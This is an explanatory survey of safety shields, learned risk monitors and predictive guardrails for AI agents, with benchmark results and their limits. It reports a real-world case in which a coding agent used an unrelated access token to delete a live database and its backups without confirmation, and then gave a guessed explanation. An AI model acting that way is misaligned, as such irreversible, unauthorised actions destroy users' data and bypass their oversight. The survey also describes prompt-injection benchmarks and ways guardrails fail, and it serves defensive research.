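The database example from earlier has six states. Suppose a designer cuts these to four by recording only whether the backup is complete, so that "absent" and "half-made" both become "incomplete". The action "finish backup" now has two possible outcomes from "incomplete", because it completes a half-made backup but does nothing if no backup exists. A sound model has to include both outcomes.

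With live data and an incomplete backup, every action in the model can now lead to disaster. Even after "finish backup", the model allows the backup to remain incomplete and the disk to fail. The shield therefore labels the state dangerous and blocks every action, including "finish backup", the only one that would have saved an agent with a half-made backup.

A standard repair is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000 for checking hardware and software. The program takes the path that raised the alarm and tries to replay it in the detailed model. Here the path is "finish backup, backup still incomplete, disk fails". The path is possible if the backup is absent at the start, so the alarm is genuine in that case, but it is impossible if the backup is half-made, because finishing always succeeds. The program therefore splits "incomplete"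 back into these two states and computes the shield again. In this small case, the result is the original table. In a large system, a few splits may be enough, so that most of the detail can stay out.

The replay needs a detailed model, or at least someone who knows for certain what "finish backup" can do. For a circuit, the design provides that model. For an online shop that an agent visits, the designer has only the running site. A test purchase can confirm an alarm by producing the bad outcome, but a hundred good purchases don't prove that the bad outcome is impossible, so a careful designer ends up keeping most of the false alarms.

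Refinement also starts only from an alarm, so it can only make a cautious model less cautious. If the small model lacks a real transition, the omission triggers no alarm and refinement doesn't correct it.

A shield might learn the missing transitions from experience. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes a shield that learns its model while the agent trains. The safety theorem applies once the learned model is a sound abstraction of the real system, but because the shield blocks some actions, the data may never become complete enough to guarantee such a model. The paper partly addresses this problem by showing that if the agent eventually tries every action available to it, and its episodes are long enough to reach every state, the data come to cover everything the shield allows. From then on, the shield blocks every unsafe action. This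 guarantee holds only in the limit, and before then the agent learns that a deletion is fatal by performing it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a company's only database.

### One missing fact about the backup

In the original example, the shield lets the agent delete a live volume whenever a complete backup exists, because the agent can restore the volume from it. Suppose now that the hosting service stores backups that survive a disk failure, but deletes each backup along with the volume it came from. The model predicts that deleting the volume leads to "live data gone, backup complete", but it actually leads to "live data gone, backup absent", which is unsafe. Because the model lacks this transition, the shield allows the action that destroys both copies. Every other entry in the table is still correct, so a test that never tried this deletion would not reveal the error.

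A designer who doesn't know how the service stores its backups can include both outcomes in the model, so that deleting a volume may leave a complete backup or none. The shield then blocks every deletion of a live volume. This is sound however the service works, but if the backups are independent of the volume, it needlessly prevents the agent from ever retiring an old server. The designer can fix this by adding one yes-or-no fact to the model, whether the backup depends on the volume. The model grows from six states to twelve, and the shield blocks a deletion only when it would also destroy the backup. However, the shield must be able to look that fact up, and many services don't offer an easy way to do so.

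A model can also be too cautious. Suppose the designer assumes that a disk failure might also destroy the backup, perhaps because both are in the same building. Then, as with a backup on the same disk, no state is safe and no shield exists. The assumption is correct, since no storage is perfectly safe, but the model no longer distinguishes waiting from purging the backup.

Adding probabilities restores the distinction. Suppose the disk fails after 0.1% of actions, and one failure in a hundred also destroys the backup. Over ten steps, an agent that keeps its complete backup has a risk of about 0.01%, while purging still has a risk of about 0.2%. The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues, set to allow up to twice the lowest available risk, would permit waiting and block the purge. To apply it, someone has to know the one-in-a-hundred figure, at least roughly.

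The model has to include the location of the backup, even though no safety rule mentions it and it may never change while the agent runs, because it affects which states an action can lead to. Abstraction is hard to do by intuition because people list the things they want to protect, while the dangerous omissions tend to be links between those things.

### The PocketOS deletion

A widely reported incident in April 2026 had much the same form. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives founder Jer Crane's account. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. It used an access token from an unrelated file.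 Crane had created the token for managing web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The deletion erased the live database and its attached backups in nine seconds, with no request for confirmation.

Railway's documentation already listed the caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the deletion ran immediately and cascaded to the backups, which then looked unavailable. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and PocketOS got its data back.

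No shield was running, but one built on the six-state model would have allowed the deletion if it had detected a complete backup. It could also have misidentified the database that the deletion would affect. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy used for testing. A language model's later account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the confusion is plausible. A model of the system would therefore need to record which environments use each volume.

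Railway has since changed what the command does. According to Abdelwahab, deletions through the API now take effect after 48 hours, customers can undo them in the meantime, and backups are kept for longer. Railway's August 2026 documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. With this delay, a shield that treats the deletion as final is more cautious than it needs to be. If Railway had shortened a delay instead of adding one, a sound model would have become unsound without its owner changing it. An agent that works through other people's services depends on many commands that can change in this way.

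### Learning the small model from recorded runs

If nobody can write the small model by hand, a program can estimate one from recordings. ProbGuard is a monitor of this kind for language-model agents. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, introduced it under its earlier name, and a revised version is due at ASE 2026, a software-engineering conference. It works in five steps:

1. Experts describe the situation with predicates, which are facts that are either true or false. For a household robot that must not leave a stove unattended, they might be "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each combination of answers is one abstract state, so three predicates give at most eight.
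2. The developers record runs of the agent, translate every moment into an abstract state and count how often each state follows each other one. The frequencies define a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of the next state from the current state alone.
3. PRISM, an established model checker, computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from each state of the chain onwards.
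4. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up its current state and compares that probability with a threshold $\theta$. A higher $\theta$ is stricter.
5. If the probability is below $\theta$, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt with the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence. The warning is advice, and the agent still chooses its next action. In another mode, ProbGuard stops the task.

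Thirty recordings will miss many rare moves, so the counting step includes a correction called Laplace smoothing. If the recordings contain $n_i$ departures from state $i$, of which $n_{ij}$ lead to state $j$, and the designers consider $k_i$ successors possible, the estimated probability is

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$

After 30 departures with three possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, about 3%, instead of zero.

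In an early example, the chain gives a 4% probability at the start of a robot's task that a metal fork will end up inside a running microwave. The probability rises to 34% once the fork is inside. The monitor's limit is 5%, so it intervenes after the robot puts the fork in but before the robot turns the microwave on.

The computation resembles the one for probabilistic shields. Write $r(i)$ for the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $i$. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 once the task has finished safely, and elsewhere

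$$r(i) = \sum_j \hat P(j \mid i)\, r(j).$$

A shield's equation takes a minimum over the agent's actions, so it gives the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on. ProbGuard's equation has no such minimum and gives the risk if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recordings. This can be an advantage with the half-made backup, which a probabilistic shield may let an agent leave unfinished again and again. If the recordings come from an agent that habitually puts off finishing the backup, ProbGuard's chain gives the half-made state a high risk.

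The method's weakness is its choice of predicates. The ASE version takes them from the safety rule itself, which keeps the chain small and saves experts a good deal of work. For the rule "never be without both live data and a complete backup", it would track only those two facts, not where the backup is stored. The recordings could show that deleting the live data can also delete the backup only if some of them contained such a deletion. Even then, the chain would average over services where this happens and services where it doesn't.

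### What thirty recordings can support

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They recorded 30 runs of each task to learn its chain. The results depended heavily on what ProbGuard did after detecting a risk:

| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
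| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| stop the task | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| stop the task | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop the task | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop the task | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Warning the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original completions. Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but kept less than a fifth of the completions. Warning is clearly the better tradeoff here, but it works only because this agent often heeds the warnings, which the method does not force it to do.

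The other experiment used Apollo, an autonomous-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control code. The results show that the method can predict trouble from a vehicle's state, but they are weak evidence about agents that browse or write code, because Apollo is not a language-model agent. Wang and Sun again learned each chain from 30 recordings, then measured how long before a collision or traffic violation the first warning came.

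At $\theta = 0.3$, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But in three of the seven scenarios it warned less than a second ahead. In one of those the lead was 0.01 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 centimetres. At $\theta = 0.7$, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised false alarms on every safe drive, so it was no more useful than a device that always warns.

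ProbGuard also comes with a theorem, but these experiments fall well short of its conditions. The theorem states that with enough recordings, the learned probability of staying safe will be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with confidence $1-\delta$. The required number of visits to each state $i$ is

$$n_i \ge \left(\tfrac{11}{10}B\right)^2 \cdot \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta'}\cdot c_i,$$

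where $\delta'$ is $\delta$ divided by the number of states, and $c_i$ is at most a quarter and depends on how often each successor follows. The important term is $B$, the conditioning number, which measures how much a small error in one transition can grow in the final answer.

In driving, $B$ can be very large. The car remains in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of control cycles, and moves between states have probabilities below 0.00001. Suppose a state has two exits, a crash and a safe arrival, each with a probability of 0.00001 per cycle. Half of all drives from that state then end in a crash. If the estimate for the crash exit is too high by just 0.00001, the computed share of crashes rises to two thirds. Wang and Sun measured a $B$ of $10^7$ to $10^8$. The bound grows with $B^2$, which is at least $10^{14}$. At ten cycles a second, $10^{14}$ visits to one state would take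 about 300,000 years.

For driving, the model therefore uses raw frequencies instead of smoothed ones. This lowers the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 recordings for an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence. It also narrows the guarantee, which treats any move absent from the recordings as impossible. The household tasks keep the smoothing and require between 530 and 100,000 recordings. Thirty recordings are too few in either case, since a failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of appearing in none of them.

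Wang and Sun say they chose a small budget to test whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data, and the household results suggest that it is. The experiments support treating the monitor as a good heuristic, but the certificate requires far more data.

### Two problems that more recordings do not solve

A shield's model describes what each action does, so it holds for any agent. ProbGuard's chain has no actions and describes one agent and its environment together, so the old counts no longer apply if either changes. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, accept the same limit for their own probabilistic guarantees: after an update to the language model, somebody has to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. Companies replace the models behind their agents every few months. The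 household experiment also needed recordings of each task in advance, but by definition nobody has listed an open-ended agent's tasks. The monitor's warnings also change the agent's behaviour, and therefore the process that the chain describes.

The other problem comes from merging states. A Markov chain assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next, which can be true of the real states but false of the merged ones. In the database model that records only "complete" or "incomplete", suppose that disks never fail. In half of the recorded runs, the agent has started a backup and finishes it on the next step, while in the other half it never starts one. The chain combines both cases into a single "incomplete" state with a fixed chance of moving to "complete" at each step. It therefore predicts that every backup will eventually be complete, although half of them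 never will be. Collecting more runs doesn't correct this error, because it only makes the estimate of that chance more precise. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors from a poor abstraction, and they leave the refinement of abstractions to future work.

Recording the history can help. In this example, whether the agent had chosen "start backup" would distinguish the two kinds of run. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls an environment conditionally deterministic if the history of abstract states and actions always determines the real history. But keeping histories makes the model grow again, which the abstraction was supposed to prevent. A worst-case shield on a sound abstraction doesn't need histories. It allows for everything that any of the merged states could do, so it doesn't matter which one is real, but this causes false alarms like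 the one about the half-made backup.

### Facts that arrive later

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check, however well built, can certify an agent as safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock and bring water where needed. Before the robot sets off, a check can compare its plan with the caregiver's authority and the privacy rules. A check can detect that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure only after sensor data come in, and can detect a resident stepping into the corridor only while the robot is moving. They conclude that an agent needs three separately certified layers, one for each stage.

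The core of the argument is correct. If two runs have the same plan but Room 15 is open in one and closed in the other, a check based only on the plan must give both the same result, so it cannot be exactly right about both. The same limit applies to a filter that checks the command "delete volume" without information about where the backup is.

An early check can still be safe in both runs by refusing the plan. A worst-case shield does this whenever it blocks a purge before anyone knows whether the disk will fail. Bensalem and colleagues assume such refusals away because they consider worst-case bounds too conservative for practical use, and they state in their appendix that they do not claim logical impossibility under every definition. How much a worst-case bound blocks varies greatly between environments. It blocks one action out of six when there is a complete, independent backup, but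 every action when a disk failure may destroy the backup too. So "structurally required" in their title depends on a judgement about how much blocking is acceptable.

They also answer the obvious counterexample, a single component that checks again as each new fact comes in, by counting it as three layers with hidden boundaries. That makes the claim hard to refute but also rather weaker than it sounds, since a shield that looks up the current state before every action already takes in later facts. The practical case for visible boundaries is better, because engineers can test each stage separately and find out which one fails.

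Their example suggests how much safety this might provide. They assume success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for the three layers, loosely based on published results. However the failures overlap, all three layers succeed at least $0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 77\%$ of the time. If the earlier checks remove plans that would have caused trouble later, and the second and third rates rise to 94% and 96%, the product of the three rates is about 86%. Roughly one task in seven would still violate at least one guarantee. Even these rates are illustrative, because standard statistical bounds assume independent samples, while each step of a language-model agent depends on the steps before it. Several layers may also rely on the same language model and fail together.

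## Can a language model predict consequences instead?

A shield needs a model of what each action does, and ProbGuard needs recordings of the agent. Neither exists for a website that the agent opens for the first time. A large language model can still guess what follows a click on "Delete account", because its training text includes manuals, forum posts and code for thousands of programs. A predictive guardrail uses a language model to forecast an action's consequences before it runs, then uses the forecast to decide whether to allow the action or return it to the agent.

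The technique grew out of attempts to make agents more capable. WebDreamer (Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to describe what each candidate action would do to a web page and to score the predicted result, and the scores guide the agent's choice. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of forecast for safety. It describes an agent that gets a Python project running by upgrading the computer's own copy of Python. The upgrade breaks package managers and system services that depended on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the operating system. A filter that considers only the current screen would probably allow the upgrade.

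### How SafePred checks an action

Before the task starts, a language model rewrites the relevant safety documents as a list of rules. SafePred adds one general rule, that every action must serve the user's task. Each action then goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an action. The forecasting model receives it together with a text outline of the controls on the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's current plan and up to seven recent steps.
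2. The model writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen.
3. It also writes a long-term forecast. This covers whether the action advances the task, creates obstacles that are hard to undo, or leads away from the goal.
4. It lists the rules that these outcomes would break and explains why. A fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is within a set limit, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives the explanation and some advice, revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a maximum number of attempts.

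In one case, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights and enter the placeholder "password" at the password prompt. The forecast was that the credential could end up in logs or shared code. After receiving this warning, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to type the real password.

SafePred resembles a post-shield from the outside, but its computation is almost entirely different. A shield covers every outcome in its model, whereas SafePred's language model describes only one possible future. SafePred has no safe set, so it can't guarantee that the agent will still have a safe action after the next step, and no theorem limits how often its forecasts are wrong. The same language model also judges whether its forecast breaks a rule.

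In return, the guardrail works on screens that nobody has modelled, and its rules can be ordinary sentences. A language model can try to enforce rules that a shield comparing numbers could not, such as "Never send a misleading email".

### Why it does not simulate step by step

SafePred could forecast the next screen, feed that forecast back in, and continue until a harm appeared or the task ended. Chen and colleagues decided against this partly because such simulations drift. If each step is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, a forecast of $h$ steps is wholly correct with probability

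$$p^h.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a five-step forecast is right 77% of the time and a 20-step forecast 36% of the time. For a 20-step forecast to be right 90% of the time, the model would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

The formula is too simple in two ways. Real errors aren't independent, because a forecast that predicts the wrong screen gets most of the following screens wrong too. A safety check also doesn't need every detail to be right. A forecast can misplace a button and still correctly predict that the backup will be gone.

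Chen and colleagues give another reason not to simulate step by step, and better forecasting would not remove it. An attacker or a change in the environment can introduce a danger at any later stage, and a simulation that starts from the current screen cannot include it. SafePred therefore judges long-term risk directly, in one step. This keeps errors from accumulating across steps, but it leaves no intermediate predictions to check against what later happened. The model may be reasoning about causes, or it may have learned that certain commands sound irreversible.

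### How much the forecasts added

The main tests used an agent running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the forecaster. OS-Harm provided 100 desktop tasks, and WASP provided 84 web tasks containing prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in a page for the agent to follow. A language model judged whether the agent had complied with the rules. Compliance rose from 87.0% without a guardrail to 99.0% with SafePred on OS-Harm, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP.

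Most of these large gains have little to do with foresight. Chen and colleagues class every attack in WASP as a short-term risk. HarmonyGuard, an earlier system that checks actions against written rules without forecasting, reached 92.9% compliance on WASP. Its compliance differs from SafePred's by four tasks out of 84, although SafePred's agent completed far more tasks.

The evidence on delayed harm is thin. It comes from 44 OS-Harm tasks, and the unguarded agent already complied in 41 of them (93.2%), so SafePred could improve on only three. SafePred complied in all 44, but so did an agent given only a generic safety prompt, which completed just one task (2.3%). SafePred's reported completion rate for this group is 35.0%, the same as its overall rate, but the counts for the remaining tasks imply 11 out of 44 (25%). The unguarded agent completed ten.

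Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks mostly test immediate violations and lack delayed or cumulative harms. They also trained a small forecaster, SafePred-8B, on forecasts that larger models had made on OS-Harm. It reached 94% compliance on OS-Harm, but that is little evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar software. With the large forecaster, the agent used nearly twice as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and took about three times as long.

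### Forecasting a phone screen

On a phone, one tap can send a payment. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters to look at a screenshot and a proposed tap, describe the next screen, and label the action safe or unsafe. The model describes the screen in words rather than generating an image because safety usually depends on what the screen does rather than how it looks. A separate check screens the user's request at the start. If either check finds a danger, SeerGuard refuses the whole task, whereas SafePred sends the action back for revision.

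They tested it on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 risky and 100 harmless phone tasks. Their Risk-Cost Score combines two kinds of error, completing risky tasks and refusing harmless ones, so lower is better. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, the score for an agent running on GPT-5.1 fell from 0.301 to 0.145. Scores for agents on Gemini 3.1 and Qwen3-VL fell by similar proportions.

Such a score can hide a large loss of usefulness. Yu and colleagues also report it with equal weights, so we can solve for the two error rates. For the GPT-5.1 agent, completion of risky tasks fell from about 37% to 13%, while refusal of harmless tasks rose from about 1% to 22%. The same calculation on their companion score, which counts good outcomes, shows that completion of harmless tasks fell from about 92% to 65%. That loss may be acceptable on a phone with a banking app, but it is larger than the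 "minimal usability loss" they describe. Stopping the task also reduced usefulness for ProbGuard.

The forecasts were decent. The model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. Guessing would score about 50% if the two answers were equally common. Recognising danger was harder. In a test with 102 unsafe and 102 safe recorded runs, the model caught 79% of the unsafe runs but, judging by its precision, also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Most real phone use is harmless, so at that rate nearly all the alarms would be false.

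### Removing tools, summarising the future

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that, like a pre-shield, limits an agent's tools before it chooses one. The guardrail is built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools and data, and runs on the server that supplies the tools. Its model predicts the state a tool call will produce, labels that state safe, critical or unsafe, and identifies the tools that could cause irreversible harm from there. If the predicted state is unsafe, the server blocks the call. Otherwise it runs the call and leaves those tools off the next list it offers the agent. For example, an agent that has just gained administrator access might not be offered a tool for switching off the firewall.

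The formal part of the paper comes close to a shield. It defines a state as unsafe if it is a failure, or if every available action is certain to lead to an unsafe state. It then claims that any other state offers at least one action with no risk. This is true if each action has a single certain outcome, but not if outcomes depend on chance. In the database with live data and no backup, every action carries a 0.1% risk of loss. The state doesn't count as unsafe, because no action is certain to fail, but the rule would leave the agent with no permitted action. The running system also applies these definitions through a learned model, so it would have no guarantee even if the claim were corrected.

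On ToolEmu, a set of tasks with simulated tools, SafeMCP raised the safety score of a GPT-4o agent from 0.42 to 0.99, while its usefulness score fell from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and usefulness fell from 0.54 to 0.42. The training data used tools from ToolEmu and from AgentHarm, another of the three test sets, so it already covered much of the environment. Wang, Ren and colleagues list transfer to new domains without extensive local data as an open problem, and it is the main one for an open-ended agent.

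*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains guardrails to predict further ahead. A single model first writes a summary of how the rest of the run is likely to go, then judges safety from the history and the summary together. In the paper's example, an agent has set up a graphics workflow that needs an old display driver, and later plans to install a newer driver for another task. The update is routine by itself but would break the earlier work. To notice this, the guardrail has to connect two tasks that may be many steps apart.

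Xiong and colleagues trained their guardrail model on 75,180 labelled examples from simulated runs. Across four benchmarks, it cut the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes from 39.7% to 7.1%. On AgentDojo, one of the four, the agent completed 68.0% of harmless tasks with or without the guardrail. The rate fell most on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans on a computer, from 84.2% to 7.5%. For LPS-Bench, however, they report only the unsafe outcomes, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored even better.

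*DreamGuard* (2026) uses a model that compresses the run so far into a latent state, much as DreamerV2 did for Atari screens, and predicts how a proposed action would change that state instead of writing a forecast. It uses the prediction to estimate both the immediate hazard and the risk of the whole run up to that point. The latent state is a list of numbers, and updating it should take less computation than writing a paragraph before every click, but a person can't read the numbers to find out what the model predicted.

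### Advice, a gate, or no forecast

All these systems bundle a forecast with something else, such as extra training, a list of rules or a second chance for the agent. An improvement in the final score therefore doesn't show that the forecast caused it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to separate these effects by giving forecasts three levels of influence:

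- With no prediction, the agent acts on its own judgement.
- With advice, the agent may consult a forecasting model and may ignore what it learns.
- With a gate, every eligible action needs a forecast, and the guardrail blocks the action if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then revises it and the check starts again.

The experiments used four agents and two environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital office work with rules about tools, files and the flow of information, and IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks. In the main tests, the same language model served as both agent and forecaster. In the table, adherence is a score out of 100 for staying within the rules, and completion is a score for finishing the work. "Safe success" is the percentage of household runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks. Each cell gives the results for no prediction,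 advice and gate, in that order.

| Agent | Office adherence | Office completion | Household safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 73.40 / 85.10 | 83.63 / 84.42 / 82.41 | 22.98 / 24.22 / 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 70.12 / 72.20 | 88.07 / 88.21 / 88.16 | 20.38 / 20.00 / 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 62.54 / 74.50 | 85.69 / 84.22 / 77.26 | 28.29 / 28.86 / 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 75.12 / 78.29 | 89.81 / 83.31 / 85.15 | 27.50 / 22.00 / 26.00 |

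The paper's title is more pessimistic than its office results, where the gate raised adherence for all four agents. GPT-5.6-Terra's adherence rose from 72.51 to 78.29, while its completion fell from 89.81 to 85.15. Completion also fell for two of the other agents and stayed about the same for Gemini. Advice was much less useful than the gate and lowered adherence for two of the four agents.

On household tasks, Gemini's safe success rose by more than 12 points with the gate, but the other three agents did worse, some only slightly. The share of GPT-5.6-Terra's attempted actions that failed rose from 6.08% to 12.66%.

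Some of these differences are probably chance. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success fell by 5.5 points when it could request forecasts, although it never did, so either the tool's presence changed its behaviour or household scores vary by several points between runs. The fall with the gate was smaller, at 1.5 points. In the office tasks, the Qwen agent without predictions scored 76.81, 78.79 and 77.40 in three comparisons, so Gemini's gain of 2.69 points there is also weak evidence. The gains of 8 points for Qwen and 10 for GLM are harder to attribute to chance.

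With the gate, agents used 6.31 times as many tokens per office task as without predictions, and 3.15 times as many per household task. Most of the extra tokens went to making repeated forecasts, resending the history and rules each time, and revising blocked actions.

Agents that could choose whether to consult the forecaster did so in 25% to 47% of the office runs. They changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but the share of recorded corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

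Zhao and colleagues show that giving a forecast more influence doesn't reliably make an agent safer, and that the effect depends on the model and the setting. Their results don't show that predictive guardrails fail in general, because their online tests used general-purpose models with a procedure based on SafePred's and did not include the specially trained models of SeerGuard, SafeMCP or JANUS.

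### Rare harms and distant harms

The next experiment tested the forecasts alone, without running the agent. Seven models received the beginning of a recorded run and a proposed action, then predicted whether a given step would be risky and which rules it would break. That step ranged from the current action to the sixth in the office runs, and from the first to the third in the household runs.

Zhao and colleagues found strong accuracy but weak recall across models and conditions. Recall, the share of harmful actions that a model detects, is the more useful measure here because a model can miss most harms and still be accurate when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and a forecaster gives ten warnings, of which five are correct. It misses 15 harms and raises five false alarms, so its accuracy is 98% but its recall is only 25%. A forecaster that never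 gave a warning would also have an accuracy of 98%, with a recall of zero.

Several models' recall fell sharply after the first step, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Some household results recovered at later steps. Giving the models the full rules for the task often helped, which suggests they missed some violations because they didn't know what counted as one.

They also compared step-by-step simulation with the direct judgement that SafePred uses, and neither was consistently better. For Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules, simulation was more accurate at the sixth action, but direct judgement caught more risks. This gives SafePred's design some support, though only from one model in one condition.

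The test poses a harder forecasting problem than a shield faces. The forecaster was scored against what the agent did in the recording, but it knew only the current action. To predict trouble at the fifth step, it had to guess four of the agent's choices as well as the environment's responses. A shield doesn't have to guess what the agent will do, because it checks whether the agent could still avoid harm. Part of the measured decline therefore reflects how unpredictable agents are. However, a practical guardrail that relies on predicting the agent has the same difficulty, and the results of Xiong and colleagues are consistent with this. Attack success averaged 28.0% across three benchmarks when their model saw only the first quarter of each run, and 7.2% when it saw the whole run.

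### Whether agents use the forecast

A correct warning helps only if it leads to a better action. To test this, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in the office tasks. Their most drastic change reversed the risk signal, so the gate blocked actions the forecaster rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. With Qwen3.5-27B, adherence was 90.1, higher than with unaltered forecasts, and completion was 13.7. With Gemini, adherence was 100.0 and completion was 4.7.

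This happens because most ordinary actions are safe, so a reversed gate blocks most of the work. The agent then does very little and rarely breaks a rule. The result is a strong reason to report completion scores alongside safety scores. It doesn't show that agents ignore the content of forecasts, because the tampering changed the gate as well as the text.

In a milder and more informative test, Zhao and colleagues kept the verdict but replaced the explanation with an unrelated remark about folders and documents. The Qwen agent's adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. For this agent, the block itself seems to have provided most of the safety, and the explanation helped it find another way to finish the job. Gemini did worse on both measures without a proper explanation, so the finding doesn't hold for every model.

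One household run shows how the process can fail even when the agent cooperates. The task was to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The danger hadn't changed, but the forecaster now rated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, on the grounds that pouring was the core of the task and careful technique would manage the hazard. The guardrail allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check. A shield looks up whether an action is allowed in the current state, so proposing the same action again in the same state can't change the result.

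Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast with the actual result of one step. They ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and checked the result against the rules. The Qwen agent's adherence was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 it reached with ordinary forecasts, and later violations still occurred. GLM's score also barely changed. Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4, so poor forecasts had been a large part of that agent's problem.

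Even a perfect one-step test isn't enough. The database agent would pass it when purging its backup, because the sandbox copy would not show the disk failure that makes the purge dangerous. Each sandbox run shows only one outcome of one action, so the test would also have to cover the possible failures and every action that might follow. Language models were supposed to make that enumeration unnecessary.

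JANUS gives the best evidence that forecasts can help a guardrail. A version trained without forecasting let through an average of 14.9% of attacks across three benchmarks, compared with 7.2% for the full model. The agent also completed fewer harmless tasks with that version. The accuracy of the forecast also mattered, because the rate fell to 5.2% when the full model received a summary of what actually happened next.

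These results conflict less than they seem to, because Xiong and colleagues' model had to learn how to use a forecast, while the general-purpose models that Zhao and colleagues tested had no special training to do so. Xiong and colleagues rewarded each forecast partly for resembling the real future and partly for leading to a correct verdict. When they rewarded only resemblance, average attack success doubled to about 14.5% and completion of harmless tasks fell from 68.0% to 35.1%.

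Two studies of world models outside safety found similar limits. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that agents may rarely call a simulator or may misread its output, and that forcing them to use it doesn't consistently help. *From Word to World* (Li and colleagues) found that the usefulness of a text-based world model depends on how complex the environment is and how much of the relevant behaviour the model has covered. A phone's settings menu should be easy to predict, because it is simple and millions of people have described it. Railway's deletion of backups along with their volume is much harder to predict, because few recordings will contain it.

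## Can reachability analysis work in homes and other unstructured places?

A household robot is easier to model in one respect than an agent that works through websites. The physics governing its movements stays the same, whereas a company can change its software overnight, as Railway changed its delete command. Engineers can measure how fast the robot turns and brakes, and a laser scanner can locate the walls. A reachability check needs little more than these measurements if the only harm that matters is hitting something. But many household accidents are spills and breakages, and nobody has usable equations for those.

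### Checking a language model's route

A reachability check doesn't depend on how a planner works, so engineers can put one around a planner that nobody fully understands. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, did this with GPT-4o, which steered a small wheeled robot. The prompt contained the robot's position, its laser readings and the distance to the goal. GPT-4o replied with speeds and turning rates for the next three steps, and a safety layer checked them:

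1. For each step, it computed the reachable set, which contains every position the robot could end up in, allowing for noise in its motion.
2. It tested whether any of these sets touched an obstacle.
3. If one did, it adjusted the speeds and turning rates to move the set away from the obstacle, then tested again.
4. If it found no safe adjustment in time, the robot carried on with its last safe plan, which ended in a stop.

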